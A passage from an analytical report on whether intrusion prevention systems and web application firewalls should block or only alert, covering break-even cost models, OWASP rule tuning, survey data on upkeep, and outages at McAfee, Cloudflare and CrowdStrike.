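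The operator may also have a cheaper response than blocking. A firewall can challenge visitors to prove they are human, which might cost 1 per legitimate visitor instead of 20. Some attackers would pass the challenge in practice, but if it stopped attacks as well as a block would, the break-even probability at r = 0.1 would fall from 31% to 2%, and the website could reasonably challenge everyone who set off an alarm.

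A threshold calculated for one response should not be used for another. *From Reconnaissance to Response* (2026) applies a game-theoretic model to the casino company MGM Resorts, where a single alert about a suspicious login raises the estimated chance of a breach from 2% to 37.9%, above the model's threshold of 21.9%. The paper uses this threshold to trigger closer monitoring in one passage and the isolation of systems in another. Isolation disrupts far more legitimate work than monitoring does, so it should require stronger evidence.

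A simulation in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compared human review of every alert with automatic containment by a language model. The model isolated a machine or account when it was at least 80% confident of an attack, closed alerts that it judged benign, and left the rest to a person. It took 16 containment actions a day, of which two were mistakes. The median time to contain an attack was 8.9 minutes with the model and 28.7 minutes with human review.

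But it contained only 17 of the 73 attacks, while the reviewers contained 32. The model had closed some real attacks as benign, so nobody looked at them. The break-even formula doesn't account for this kind of loss, because it compares blocking on an alarm with passing the alarm to a person, not with discarding it.

### Harmless attacks, valuable customers and forged traffic

Many attack requests hit nothing vulnerable, because automated scanners try the same flaws on every website they find, including sites that have never run the affected software. L must therefore be the average loss over all real alarms. If one attack request in 1,000 succeeds and a success costs 50,000, then L is 50. Using the cost of a whole breach for L greatly overstates the case for blocking, but operators who have stopped worrying about scanners may understate it, because a request that will succeed can look exactly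 like the others.

C is also an average, and legitimate users differ in value. Suppose a rule wrongly matches 100 requests, 99 from a price-comparison program and one from a customer placing an order worth 2,000. If blocking the program costs nothing, the average cost is 20, but an exception for the order page would let the rule block the rest at no cost. One person can also cause many false alarms. If a customer's login token happens to resemble an attack, the customer may trigger 30 false alarms by retrying, and the business loses one customer rather than 30.

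Forged traffic is a more awkward problem, because an attacker can put another party's address on a packet and so choose whom the system blocks. A forgery does little harm if the system drops only the packet or request that matched, since the innocent party never sent it. But some systems also block the sender's address for an hour or a day. An attacker can then make a company's IPS cut off a supplier or the DNS servers the company uses.

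This is harder against a web application firewall. A web request normally needs a two-way connection, which an attacker can't easily complete from a forged address because the replies go to the address's real owner. But the attacker can instead send hostile requests from an office or mobile network where thousands of people share one public address, so that a block on that address affects all of them. The attacker can also put a link containing an attack string on a popular page, so that innocent visitors' browsers send the string.

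If a firewall inspects responses and withholds pages that seem to contain leaked database errors, someone may also be able to make a whole page unavailable by posting a comment that imitates such an error.

In monitor mode, these tricks produce only misleading alerts, although enough of them could keep the staff from noticing a real attack. In blocking mode, the attacker can choose the victim whose blocking does the most harm, so an average C taken from ordinary traffic is too low. Dropping a request and banning its sender should be separate decisions, because a ban has a much larger C and needs stronger evidence that the sender is who it appears to be.

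### When alerts have to wait

In the break-even formula, r is fixed, but how quickly staff respond depends partly on how many alarms they receive. In an early model by Yue, Cakanyildirim and Ryu, alarms from legitimate and hostile events arrive at random, and a fixed number of investigators work through them. The average delay is 1 divided by the difference between the number of alarms the investigators can handle per day and the number that arrive.

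Suppose a team can investigate 120 alerts a day. If 100 arrive each day, the average delay is 72 minutes. If 115 arrive, it is almost five hours, and from 120 upwards the backlog keeps growing. One noisy new rule that adds 15 alerts a day can therefore quadruple the delay for every other alert. Blocking on a reliable rule instead of alerting may shorten the delay for the others, provided nobody has to check each block.

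Yue and colleagues compare two responses to an alarm. In the passive response, legitimate connections continue, but attacks do damage until someone investigates. In the active response, the system ends the connection immediately. Staffing affects the delays in both, since a wrongly disconnected user presumably has to wait until an investigator finds the mistake.

A later model by Yue and Çakanyildirim (2007), in *Intrusion Prevention in Information Systems*, lets the firm change its policy over time. The firm chooses how sensitive to make its detector and whether to investigate alarms or reject the events outright. Rejection is not always the better policy when damage is costly, because the choice also depends on how fast alarms accumulate and how fast staff can clear them.

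This is consistent with the break-even formula, in which a larger L lowers the threshold when r is fixed. If L rises from 50 to 1,000 while r rises from 0.8 to 0.99, the expected loss from alerting is still 10 and the break-even probability is still 67%. A bank with much to lose and a very fast team might therefore reasonably block no more than a small shop with little to lose and a slower team.

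The best mode can also change with the time of day. If r is 0.8 during office hours and 0.1 at night, the second rule in the table should alert during office hours and block at night, assuming the mix of traffic and the harm from a wrongful block stay the same.

Waiting for more evidence before acting can sometimes help the operator. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* starts from the same base-rate problem as Axelsson. It treats acting on every signal as too costly and ignoring signals as a waste of the system, and proposes waiting-time policies instead. Such a policy makes sense if further evidence arrives quickly, as when an intruder has to take several steps, but it doesn't help against a single request that steals the data.

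### Attackers who react

The analysis so far has assumed that the number of attacks does not depend on what the operator does. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan (2003), in *Configuration of Intrusion Detection Systems*, argue that this assumption is a basic weakness of using decision theory to configure detectors, because hackers change their behaviour in response. They compared decision theory with game theory, in which the firm and the hackers each anticipate the other's choices. Firms had lower costs with game theory in most circumstances, because decision theory often set the detector too high or too low.

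A detector's value then depends largely on deterrence. Cavusoglu, Mishra and Raghunathan (2005), in *The Value of Intrusion Detection Systems in Information Technology Security Architecture*, found that a firm gains from an IDS only if its detection rate exceeds a critical value, which depends on what hackers stand to gain and lose. Below that value the firm is worse off than with no IDS, though a firm that configures the system optimally is never worse off for having it.

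In *Assessing the Value of Network Security Technologies*, Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu (2007) give the critical detection rate as the hacker's gain from an undetected intrusion divided by the penalty if the firm detects it. If a hacker gains 60 and the penalty is 100, the IDS must detect at least 60% of intrusions. In the model, the firm pays for each manual investigation, which always reveals whether the user is hacking. With a poor detector, the firm checks every alarm and treats unflagged users as somewhat less likely to be hackers. Checking those users is then worthwhile only if hacking is more common than it would be without the IDS, and in equilibrium hacking rises to that level.

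They also examined what happens when a firm puts an IDS behind a firewall that refuses access to some outside users. When both have the best settings, the firewall should refuse fewer users than it would alone, because the IDS and the investigators can catch some of the intruders it lets in. With poor settings, the firm can do worse with both than with either alone. This supports blocking less where there is good detection behind the block, although the model's firewall refuses users rather than individual requests.

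These results are weaker evidence about monitor mode than they may appear. Cavusoglu and Cavusoglu assume that the IDS only raises alarms, reasoning that many commercial products did not support active response because of false positives. So they never compare a detector that blocks with the same detector in monitor mode. They also assume that a hacker whom the firm detects makes no net gain. This fits an employee who would lose their job, but not an anonymous attacker abroad who can try again from another address. Most attackers of a public website are more like the anonymous attacker, so alerts probably deter them very little.

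Game theory is also harder to use. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan acknowledge that it requires figures for attackers' gains and losses, which are difficult to estimate, whereas decision theory requires the probability of an attack, which is easier to obtain. When the two methods produce similar settings, decision theory costs the firm the same or less. An operator can therefore reasonably start with the break-even formula, using a value of P from a period in monitor mode, but should estimate P again after turning blocking on, because attackers who notice that their requests fail will change them, while legitimate requests that resemble attacks will keep arriving.

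## What does it take to tune a system until it can block?

An operator who works out the break-even probability may find that many of the firewall's rules fall short of it. Tuning can bring them above it, because removing a rule's false alarms raises the share of its alarms that are real. The OWASP rules are a good example because the project and its developers have published the whole tuning procedure.

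### Choosing how strict the rules should be

The engineer first chooses one of four paranoia levels, each of which adds rules to those of the level below. According to OWASP CRS's *Paranoia Levels*, level 1 is for anyone with a web server, and its rules hardly ever produce false positives. Level 2 suits an ordinary online shop and level 3 an online bank. At level 4 the rules detect almost every attack but also match a lot of legitimate traffic, and removing the false positives could take many weeks.

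LevelBlue, a security company, says many new users and large content delivery networks had held off on using the rules because they could not put them into production quickly without interruptions. The levels let them start with the most reliable rules.

The level determines which rules can add points to a request's score, and the threshold sets the score at which the firewall blocks the request. OWASP CRS advises against running level 3 with a threshold of 10 in the hope that the additional rules will make up for the higher threshold. An attack that matches only one rule would still score no more than 5 and get through.

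### From 10,000 down to 5

The firewall then has to inspect real traffic for a while without blocking any. The engineer can put it in monitor mode or, following Christian Folini's method, leave it in blocking mode with a threshold of 10,000.

Next, the engineer collects the matches and separates the false positives from the attacks. This is difficult because the log contains the text that matched but not the sender's intention. In O'Reilly's *How to tune your WAF installation to reduce false positives*, Folini suggests looking only at requests from known users, from the company's own network or from logged-in users, though he admits that trusting every logged-in user may be naive. An engineer who mistakes an attack for a false positive and writes an exception for it will let that attack through from then on.

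A rule that raises more false alarms doesn't necessarily take more work to tune. Folini lists 11 rules that raised about 11,200 false alarms on a typical untuned site at level 3. One of them, which looks for disguised SQL commands, raised 8,188. Such matches often come from a session ID in a cookie, so a single exception might remove nearly all of them. The next rule raised only 541, but those could come from dozens of different forms, each needing its own exception.

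Folini therefore sorts the log by request and begins with the highest scores. In his example of 897,096 requests, 99.1% scored nothing. His figures for the rest give the number of requests that the firewall would have refused at each threshold if nobody had tuned it:

| Threshold | Requests refused | Added by this step |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 | 4 | 4 |
| 20 | 135 | 131 |
| 10 | 6,090 | 5,955 |
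| 5 | 6,717 | 627 |

The engineer could lower the threshold from 10,000 to 50 after dealing with only four requests. Later steps involve less work than the table suggests, because many of the rules that produce the highest scores also produce the middling ones. Folini says a round typically involves five to ten false positives, and he recommends letting the adjusted rules run for a few days before the next round.

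Most of the refusals in this example come from lowering the threshold from 20 to 10, and 5,856 of them are requests that scored exactly 10, which suggests a common cause. An engineer who stopped at 20 would have avoided those refusals, but in Folini's experience substantial protection only begins at about that point. Without tuning, a threshold of 5 would have refused one request in 134. If all of those requests were legitimate, the false alarm rate would be more than seven times the rate assumed for the website in the break-even example.

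### One false positive and its exception

OWASP CRS's *False Positives and Tuning* gives the example of a blog that runs on WordPress, a common program for publishing websites. An author submits a post with a heading, and the request contains `wp_post=<h1>Welcome+To+My+Blog</h1>`, where `<h1>` is the HTML tag for a heading.

At paranoia level 2 and above, rule 941320 matches HTML tags, because attackers use them for cross-site scripting (planting code on a page so that it runs in other visitors' browsers). A match is rated critical and adds 5 points to the request's score, so a firewall with a threshold of 5 blocks the author's post. The post was harmless because WordPress itself controls which tags an author may use.

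Once the log has shown which rule matched and in which field, the engineer has four choices: switch the rule off everywhere, stop it from inspecting the field `wp_post`, switch it off for one page, or stop it from inspecting that field on that page only. OWASP CRS chooses the second, with one line of configuration:

`SecRuleUpdateTargetById 941320 "!ARGS:wp_post"`

The exclamation mark excludes `wp_post` from rule 941320. The rule still checks every other field, and the other rules still check `wp_post`. For a similar case, the OWASP CRS (2026) guide to moving from version 3 of the rules to version 4 recommends the fourth choice, which exempts one field only on the page where a text editor saves its work. The engineer should then check that the firewall still detects known attacks.

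Even a narrow exception removes some protection. This one is safe as long as WordPress handles the tags properly. If someone later adds an extension that displays the field without checking it, rule 941320 will no longer help.

The next update would undo any edit to the rule itself. Microsoft's *Troubleshoot Web Application Firewall (WAF) for Azure Application Gateway* says that the OWASP rule sets are strict by design and that exceptions, and even disabled rules, are normal. OWASP CRS supplies ready-made exceptions for WordPress and some other popular applications, but a company that wrote its own software has to write its own exceptions.

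Tuning is worth some effort even for an operator who never intends to block. If a user's password is `/bin/bash`, which is also the location of a program on many servers, an untuned firewall may log the password every time that user logs in.

### How long it takes

Most vendors suggest watching the traffic for a few weeks before blocking. Fastly's *Web Application Firewall (WAF) (2020)*, which describes a product Fastly has since retired, strongly recommends at least two weeks. OWASP CRS also recommends at least two weeks for engineers who start from scratch, and one to two for those who carry over exceptions from an older version. Microsoft usually advises one to two weeks, but its *Frequently asked questions for Azure Web Application Firewall on Azure Front Door* says that the whole tuning process might take several weeks.

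In 2013 the Ponemon Institute asked the 42% of respondents who ran their WAF in blocking mode how long after setup they had turned blocking on. It also asked WAF operators how much time they spent each month updating each firewall's rules.

| Wait before blocking | Share | Monthly upkeep per WAF | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | Under 1 hour | 11% |
| A few hours | 14% | 1 to 4 hours | 14% |
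| A few days | 26% | 5 to 8 hours | 25% |
| A few weeks | 23% | 1 to 3 days | 24% |
| A few months | 15% | 4 to 7 days | 14% |
| Up to a year | 7% | 1 to 2 weeks | 9% |
| Over a year | 4% | Over 2 weeks | 4% |

The institute's text says that a majority needed at least a few weeks, but the shares for a few weeks or longer add up to 49%. It also describes the wait as the time spent setting up and configuring the firewall, whereas the survey question was about the time after that.

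About half of those who blocked had therefore started within days, sooner than vendors advise. Some may have had simple websites or blocked on only a few rules at first, and others may have skipped the observation period.

The institute asked this question only of people who had already turned blocking on, so these figures leave out everyone who was still tuning or had given up. Of all the respondents who answered for a WAF, about 21% had turned blocking on within a few days and 31% within a few weeks, while 53% were not blocking.

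The two sets of percentages in the table are almost identical, which is odd because the questions have little to do with each other and only the first was limited to people who blocked. This may be a coincidence, or respondents may have picked a point on a seven-step scale without working out a duration. I would not put much weight on any single row.

In 2008, John Pescatore estimated that users could take a year to trust an inline IPS to block, much longer than a fortnight. Slow devices explain part of the gap. TahawulTech quotes him blaming them as well as blocked legitimate traffic, and making the rules more accurate does not make a device fast enough.

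The vendors' figures also mostly cover time spent watching traffic, and two weeks may not be enough even for that. OWASP CRS warns that traffic during the period has to exercise every part of the application, and that engineers must test rarely used administrative functions by hand. If a company's accounts department uploads one large file at the end of each financial year, an engineer who relies on ordinary traffic could wait a year to learn whether the firewall would block it.

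### The people it takes

By 2019, the organisations in Ponemon's survey for Cequence typically had 2.5 full-time employees managing their WAFs, at an average cost of $200,500 a year. That came on top of $419,100 for products and services. The staff spent 45 hours a week responding to alerts and 16 hours creating or updating rules.

These organisations protected 158 applications on average. If all of them were behind a WAF, 16 hours a week comes to about six minutes per application, which is hardly enough to read a few log entries and write one careful exception. The staff spent nearly three times as long on alerts as on rules. Better rules would have reduced the number of alerts, but an organisation can easily stay in this position because the people who could tune the rules are busy handling the alerts.

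In their 2021 survey for Fastly, Grady and DeMattia report an average of 53 alerts a day from web application and API security tools, of which 45%, or about 24, were false. Folini's untuned site had thousands of false alarms, so the survey's respondents were presumably counting alerts that reached a person rather than every match in a log. Even at that rate, 75% of respondents said their organisation spent at least as much time on false positives as on real attacks.

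Grady and DeMattia also found that 68% of organisations wrote new rules at least monthly, and that testing typically lasted at least a week. An organisation that tests new rules for a week every month spends about 12 weeks a year testing.

Cequence and Fastly both sold alternatives to the products that respondents complained about, and the hours are respondents' own estimates. Still, both surveys, like the one from 2013, show that upkeep is a regular job. In that earlier survey, half of respondents spent more than eight hours a month on each firewall, and 27% spent at least four days.

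### Why the work does not end

An exception fits one version of an application and one version of the rules. When developers add a form that accepts formatted text, the firewall may start blocking submissions to it the same day, even if the engineer tuned the rules well for the old forms.

Rule updates cause similar trouble. Version 4 of the OWASP rules moved some rules from paranoia level 3 to level 2, so a site at level 2 will get new matches. It also gave some rules new numbers, so an old exception may no longer apply. At every level, the new version blocks requests with certain headers, including `Expect`, which some programs built with Microsoft's .NET software send routinely.

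For these reasons, OWASP CRS recommends another period of observation when upgrading, even for an operator who has blocked successfully for years. The safest way is to keep the old rules blocking and send a copy of the traffic to a second firewall that runs the new ones. Alternatively, an add-on lets one firewall run both sets, with only the old rules blocking. An operator who can do neither has to replace the old rules and return to monitor mode for one to two weeks, so maintaining the system properly can mean temporarily giving up protection.

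An engineer who wants to raise the paranoia level doesn't face this problem. The firewall can run the level 2 rules and log their matches while counting only the points from level 1. The engineer writes exceptions for the new matches and then lets the level 2 rules count too.

Operators can also postpone the work. The OWASP project's long-term version, 4.25, receives security fixes but no new rules, so that existing exceptions stay valid. AWS lets customers turn off automatic updates to its managed rules and test a new version before adopting it. These options make the workload more predictable, but an operator who stays on an old version misses the protections vendors add later.

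Staff turnover is harder to plan for. A new engineer who inherits 200 unexplained exceptions cannot know which ones keep the order form working and which only weaken protection. Deleting one in blocking mode could turn customers away, so the engineer may reasonably want another period in monitor mode to find out. The guide to version 4 advises operators to consider discarding all their exceptions and starting again if the collection is large and poorly documented, or if nobody knows anymore why some of them exist.

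### How a temporary stage becomes permanent

Some products, including Azure's Application Gateway, start in monitor mode. Microsoft's *Create Web Application Firewall policies for Application Gateway* gives Detection, the monitor mode, as the default, while its *Use Application Gateway WAF policy in prevention mode* gives prevention. The first is more likely to be right because it is more recent and contains the instructions for creating a policy, but an operator should check the setting instead of relying on either.

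AWS's managed rules block by default, so an operator who only wants to observe has to set them to Count. An operator who keeps the default settings will block on AWS but only monitor on Application Gateway.

ModSecurity is more complicated because the engine's mode and the rules' threshold are separate settings. By default, the OWASP rules are set to refuse a request that scores 5. But netnea's tutorial *Including OWASP ModSecurity Core Rule Set* starts with the request and response thresholds both set to 10,000. A reader who copies that configuration and never tunes it has a firewall that refuses almost nothing.

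Instructions for leaving monitor mode usually set a minimum period but no maximum. Microsoft tells Front Door operators to repeat the tuning process until they are satisfied that the firewall isn't blocking legitimate traffic. OWASP CRS tells its users to turn blocking back on when the false positive rate is acceptable. Because applications and rules keep changing, a cautious engineer may never be satisfied. The break-even probability would make a better stopping point, since it allows for some false positives and the engineer can check it rule by rule.

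In the meantime, a firewall in monitor mode may show no obvious sign of a problem. On Application Gateway, a policy must be enabled before it writes any logs, and its mode is a separate setting, so a list of websites with an enabled firewall also includes those in monitor mode. Microsoft warns of a similar case, in which a firewall deployed without any managed rule set does nothing against known attack patterns.

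Nobody seems to have measured how many operators stay in monitor mode by neglect rather than by choice. When the Ponemon Institute asked for reasons in 2013, its list did not include forgetting to turn on blocking or never getting round to it, and few people would admit to either under "other".

### Fixing the application instead

Some engineers think tuning is misplaced effort. shadowAuror (2026) posted *Detection Is Not Protection*, an article about monitor mode on Azure, to the forum Hacker News. The first commenter called WAFs a waste of time for everyone except hosts of common applications such as WordPress, and said people should spend the time auditing the applications they wrote.

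A page that programmers have secured against SQL injection is safe from it whether or not the firewall blocks, and nobody has to maintain exceptions for it. Fixing the code also produces no false positives. For a company with one application of its own and a firewall in monitor mode, working on the code may well be a better use of an hour than reading alerts.

Others in the discussion replied that many companies can't do this because they depend on old software or vendor-owned code, or have no developers to spare. An organisation with 158 applications probably can't audit them all on every release.

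Another reply cited React2Shell, a flaw disclosed in 2025 that let attackers run their own code on many websites built with React, a programming library. The commenter said that the large WAF providers issued rules against it within 24 hours, and that these rules protected customers who had not yet installed the patch.

That protection depends on blocking immediately. If an operator had first run the new rule in monitor mode for the usual two weeks, it would only have logged attacks when protection was most needed. A rule written for one exploit should match little legitimate traffic, so it makes sense to block on it at once, even if the rest of the firewall only alerts.

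Engineers can also tune a firewall by changing the software that triggers its rules. For example, version 4 of the OWASP rules refuses the `Expect` header, which a .NET program may send. The engineer could write an exception, but OWASP CRS advises first checking whether changing the program's settings will stop it from sending the header.

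## Has blocking caused the outages that operators fear?

Operators who leave blocking off may fear two kinds of outage. A system that works properly may block legitimate traffic by mistake, or the system itself may crash or slow down and disrupt the service. Monitor mode prevents only the first kind. Both have happened, but the best-documented outages since 2019 were mostly failures of the system itself, and monitor mode would have prevented little of the damage.

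### Wrong decisions by working systems

On 21 April 2010 the antivirus company McAfee sent customers an update to the file its software used to recognise viruses. According to US-CERT's *McAfee DAT 5958 Issues* (2010), an alert from the US government's computer emergency team, the software then mistook svchost.exe, a valid part of Windows, for malicious code on computers running Windows XP Service Pack 3. Marcho (2010), writing for Microsoft, warned that once the software quarantined the file, the computer would restart repeatedly and might crash.

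McAfee had released the update at 6 a.m. Pacific time, according to a company statement in Krebs on Security (2010), and had withdrawn it from its servers for corporate customers within about five hours. But withdrawing the update did not repair any computers. *McAfee DAT 5958 Update Issues* (Bruneau, 2010) reported that affected machines lost all network access. Companies that distributed updates with McAfee's central management tool seem to have spread the bad file faster, and the tool could no longer reach the affected machines to remove it. One reader of Krebs on Security complained of having to go to each computer in person.

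This is a clear example of the first danger, although antivirus software is not an IPS. Apart from one wrong entry in its virus file, the software worked as intended, and it did harm only because it acted on the match. US-CERT says the trouble came when the software tried to clean the file. If it had only raised alerts, McAfee's customers would have had many false alarms, but their computers would have kept working.

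The case also shows a weakness in the break-even calculation, which uses an average cost for blocking something legitimate. A rule that wrongly blocks a file found on every computer can disrupt all of them at once. It costs a company far more when a thousand employees' computers fail on the same morning than when they fail on different days, because the support staff cannot keep up and may have lost the use of their own computers too.

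McAfee's planned safeguards partly addressed this problem. 404 Tech Support (2010) lists more audits, automated change controls to stop the same error from recurring, and three levels of testing before each release. McAfee also wanted its software to leave a list of critical system files alone, but this exception could help malware evade detection, since malware often injects itself into svchost.exe.

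The list was to rely on Artemis, McAfee's online service for judging suspicious files, which later produced false detections of its own. Readers told the SANS Internet Storm Center that after a server fault Artemis was deleting legitimate files, including a phone-calling program. Because his computers were still on the network, one administrator was able to switch off the relevant detection from the central management tool, and he reported only minor damage. The harm from a wrongful block therefore depends heavily on whether the operator can still reach the affected machines to reverse it.

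The closest case for a web control comes from Cloudflare. Its customers can block automated visitors according to a bot score, which a machine-learning model calculates for each request. The model needs a file that lists the traits to consider. Cloudflare (2025) explains that on 18 November 2025 a change to database permissions filled this file with duplicates, raising the number of listed traits from about 60 to more than the 200 that the software could load.

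Cloudflare was running two versions of its proxy, the program that passes requests between visitors and websites. On the older version, every request got a bot score of zero. Cloudflare says that customers with rules to block bots would have seen large numbers of false positives, while those whose rules did not use the score saw no effect. A customer that only logged bots would have had a misleading log but would not have blocked its visitors.

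The same file made the newer version of the proxy fail, and visitors got error pages. Setting the bot rules to log would not have helped there. In Cloudflare's first account, errors began at 11:20 UTC and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, just over three hours later. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025), a plan for preventing further outages, puts the disruption at about two hours and ten minutes.

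Neither case involved a firewall rule mistaking an ordinary form field for an attack, the problem engineers spend most of their tuning time on. Such a mistake usually affects one website, whose owner has little reason to publish an account of it, so published accounts of outages probably understate how often wrongful blocks occur. Most of the unpublished ones should also be small, because an engineer who notices one can quickly return the rule to monitor mode.

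### The 46% who reported days of downtime

Surveys can reach companies that publish nothing about their outages. In their 2021 survey for Fastly, Grady and DeMattia found that 46% of respondents reported application downtime of "a few days or more" from false positives, and the same share reported this much downtime from successful attacks. Taken at face value, these figures would make blocking seem about as dangerous as being attacked.

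The figures are hard to interpret because the paper gives neither the questions nor the number of people who answered them, although it gives both for most of its other results. According to the paper, 82% of respondents' organisations, or about 410 of the 500, had suffered a successful attack in the past year. If only those 410 answered the question about attacks, 46% of them would be 38% of the whole sample, and the two shares would match only because they were percentages of different groups.

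It is also unclear what "a few days" covers. The organisations estimated that they suffered an average of 60 successful attacks a year. Three days offline for each would add up to 180 days a year, so respondents can hardly have meant the length of a typical outage. They may have added up all their outages. The average organisation had 195 applications of its own, so three days divided evenly among them would be about 22 minutes each, which would be a nuisance. Losing the main ordering system for all three days could be disastrous.

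Even if both figures are right, they do not support Grady and DeMattia's suggestion that false positives and attacks cause equal downtime. Two groups can have the same share of people above a threshold even if those people exceed it by much more in one group than in the other. Downtime is also not a good measure of the harm an attack does, since a thief can copy the customer database without disrupting the website.

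Fastly sold a firewall that it advertised as safe to run in blocking mode, so it stood to gain from a high figure for false positives. The respondents were also estimating from memory. For these reasons, the result is poor evidence of how many days anyone lost, but it is reasonable evidence that many respondents regarded false positives as a serious cause of outages, which may be enough to explain their reluctance to block.

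### Failures that monitor mode does not prevent

Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019 began with a firewall rule in monitor mode, which the company calls simulate mode. The new rule was meant to improve detection of cross-site scripting, and Cloudflare released it in this mode to measure false positives first. Graham-Cumming (2019) points out in *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* that a rule in simulate mode still has to run on real traffic.

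The rule contained a regular expression, a pattern that software compares with text. The slow part of the pattern amounted to "anything, then anything, then an equals sign, then anything". The software tries one way of dividing the text between the first two "anythings", and if that fails, it tries another. Matching `x=x` takes 23 steps. Matching `x=` followed by 20 letters takes 555, and it takes even more if the equals sign is missing.

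Cloudflare released the rule at 13:42 UTC, and it reached the whole network within seconds. Processors everywhere ran at almost full capacity, and visitors received error pages. The network lost about 80% of its traffic. Cloudflare (2019) reported the same day that the loss reached 82% at its worst. Traffic returned to normal at 14:09, after 27 minutes.

Graham-Cumming lists 11 causes of the outage. Weeks earlier, engineers trying to reduce the firewall's processor use had accidentally removed a protection against excessive use. The tests checked that the rules caught attacks and let legitimate requests through, but not how much processor time they needed. Engineers also had trouble reaching the tools to fix the problem because they logged in through Cloudflare's own network, and because a security feature had disabled the credentials of some who rarely used the internal control panel.

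Cloudflare ended the outage by turning off its firewall's managed rules worldwide at 14:07, and turned them back on at 14:52. For those 45 minutes, customers who had chosen to block attacks with the rules went without that blocking, although Cloudflare's other protections still worked.

The outage of 5 December 2025 also involved a testing tool. Cloudflare was protecting its customers against React2Shell, the flaw in websites built with React. Cloudflare (2025) reports that its firewall could hold only the first 128 kilobytes of a request's body for inspection. Engineers began raising this limit to 1 megabyte, the default in Next.js, a common framework for React websites. While gradually releasing the change, they noticed that an internal tool for testing firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Since the tool had no effect on customers' traffic, they turned it off.

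They used a system that sent the change to every server within seconds. The tool consisted of test rules that another rule called up, and nobody had ever used the emergency off switch on a rule that called up others. The proxy correctly skipped that rule, but a later piece of code, which had contained a bug for years, looked for the skipped rule's result, found nothing and stopped with an error.

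The failure lasted about 25 minutes and affected customers who accounted for about 28% of Cloudflare's web traffic. It affected only websites that were on the older proxy and had Cloudflare's managed firewall rules installed. Cloudflare does not say whether those rules had to be set to block, and nothing in its explanation suggests that this mattered. Customers on the newer proxy, which had failed in November, were unaffected.

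The largest of these failures came from CrowdStrike's Falcon, security software that companies install on their computers to detect and stop attacks, rather than from a network firewall. Part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole machine. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), the company released an update on 19 July 2024 to gather data on possible new attack techniques, and withdrew it 78 minutes later. Microsoft estimates in *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices.

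CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the template for this type of update, which had 21 fields, and the software on the customer's computer, which supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier updates had accepted anything in the last field, so the software never tried to read a 21st value. The new update required a particular value there, so the software tried to read past the end of its list, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's automatic check had approved the update because the check was also based on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

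The crash happened while the software was comparing data, before it could have decided that anything was an attack, so blocking did not cause it. Customers can set Falcon to observe, detect or prevent. Judging by CrowdStrike's description, a computer set only to detect would have crashed too.

Blocking may still have contributed indirectly. CrowdStrike says its software runs in the kernel partly to stop malicious programs and keep them from writing files to disk. It also says the kernel gives the software a better view of activity on the machine, which would be a reason to run a monitoring-only product there too.

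For an operator who already runs a product inline or in the kernel, the risk of such a failure is about the same in either mode, so it should not count against blocking in the break-even calculation.

### How often it happens

To compare these outages with the attacks that blocking stops, an operator would need to know how many systems block, for how long, and how often they fail or block something important by mistake. Neither Cloudflare nor CrowdStrike gives these figures in its post-mortems. Microsoft estimated that the CrowdStrike outage affected less than 1% of all Windows machines, but most of those machines never had CrowdStrike's software, so the figure doesn't measure the risk to companies that used it.

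Cloudflare's 2019 post-mortem has enough data to roughly estimate how often a rule change causes a global outage. The company had handled 476 changes to its managed firewall rules in the previous 60 days, and this was its first global outage in six years. At that rate, it would have made about 17,000 changes over the six years, with one global outage. The real number of changes was probably lower, since the company was smaller in earlier years, and Graham-Cumming does not count mistakes that affected only some customers.

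Time lost is a more useful measure for a customer. Cloudflare said in November 2025 that no other outage since 2019 had stopped most of its core traffic. A website that was on the newer proxy by November 2025 would have lost 27 minutes in 2019 and about three hours in the November 2025 outage. That averages roughly 17 minutes a year from mid-2013 to the end of 2025. Smaller outages would add to the total, but it is still very little compared with the days of downtime in ESG's survey, although the survey asked about wrongful blocks and these outages were system failures.

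Securosis' *Who DAT McAfee Fail?* describes incidents like McAfee's as very rare but "a train wreck" when they happen. The few available numbers are consistent with this. But an average loss of 17 minutes a year is little comfort to a business that loses them all on its busiest morning, and the average for machines that needed repair by hand would be far higher. Ten days after CrowdStrike's update, the number of its Windows sensors online was about 99% of what it had been the week before the update. That is close to normal, since the number varies by about 1% from week to week, but the repair had taken much longer than the 78 minutes the update was available.

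### What the companies changed

Cloudflare and CrowdStrike had both been careful with new software but much less careful with the data it used. Cloudflare released software first to its own employees, then to a few non-paying customers, then to three test locations and finally to everyone. Firewall rules skipped these stages because the company wanted to respond quickly to new attacks. CrowdStrike also released new versions of its software in stages, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But customers could not delay rapid updates like the one of July 2024, which also reached those who had stayed behind if their version was 7.11 or later.

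CrowdStrike now releases these updates to successively larger groups of computers, watching for crashes and false positives before each step. It also lets customers choose where and when to install them. It corrected the mismatched numbers, added a check that stops the software from reading past the end of the list, and hired two outside companies to review its code.

After the 2019 outage, Cloudflare restored the missing limit on processor use, inspected all 3,868 managed rules for similar patterns and planned to adopt pattern-matching software with a guaranteed maximum running time. It also decided to release rules in stages, except in an emergency when attacks were already under way. The exception is sensible, but it means the least tested rules may go out when engineers are most rushed.

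Cloudflare's staged release of firewall rules did not cover other kinds of change. The bot file of November 2025 and the off switch of December both reached the whole network at once. After the November outage, the company began extending staged release to such changes. It had not finished by 5 December, and it believes that finishing the work would have helped limit the second outage.

Cloudflare (2026) announced in May that the work was complete. Most internal configuration changes now spread gradually, and the system reverses them automatically if it detects trouble. If a new bot file is unreadable, the proxy keeps using the last good one. If it has none, it fails open, so both visitors and bots can reach the website. Cloudflare also built backup ways for staff to log in to 18 important services, and more than 200 employees practised using them in April 2026.

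The work itself caused an outage before it was finished. According to Cloudflare (2026), a new automated procedure for removing customers' internet addresses from its network went wrong on 20 February 2026. Cloudflare had automated the job because it considered the existing manual process too risky.

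## Have attacks succeeded because a system only watched?

An operator who leaves blocking turned off avoids blocking legitimate activity but may let through an attack the system has recognised. In the three best-documented cases, at Ireland's health service, the American retailer Target and the British outsourcing company Capita, security software raised an alert days or weeks before the worst of the damage. None of the three products was a network IPS or a WAF, and only the Irish one was certainly in monitor mode.

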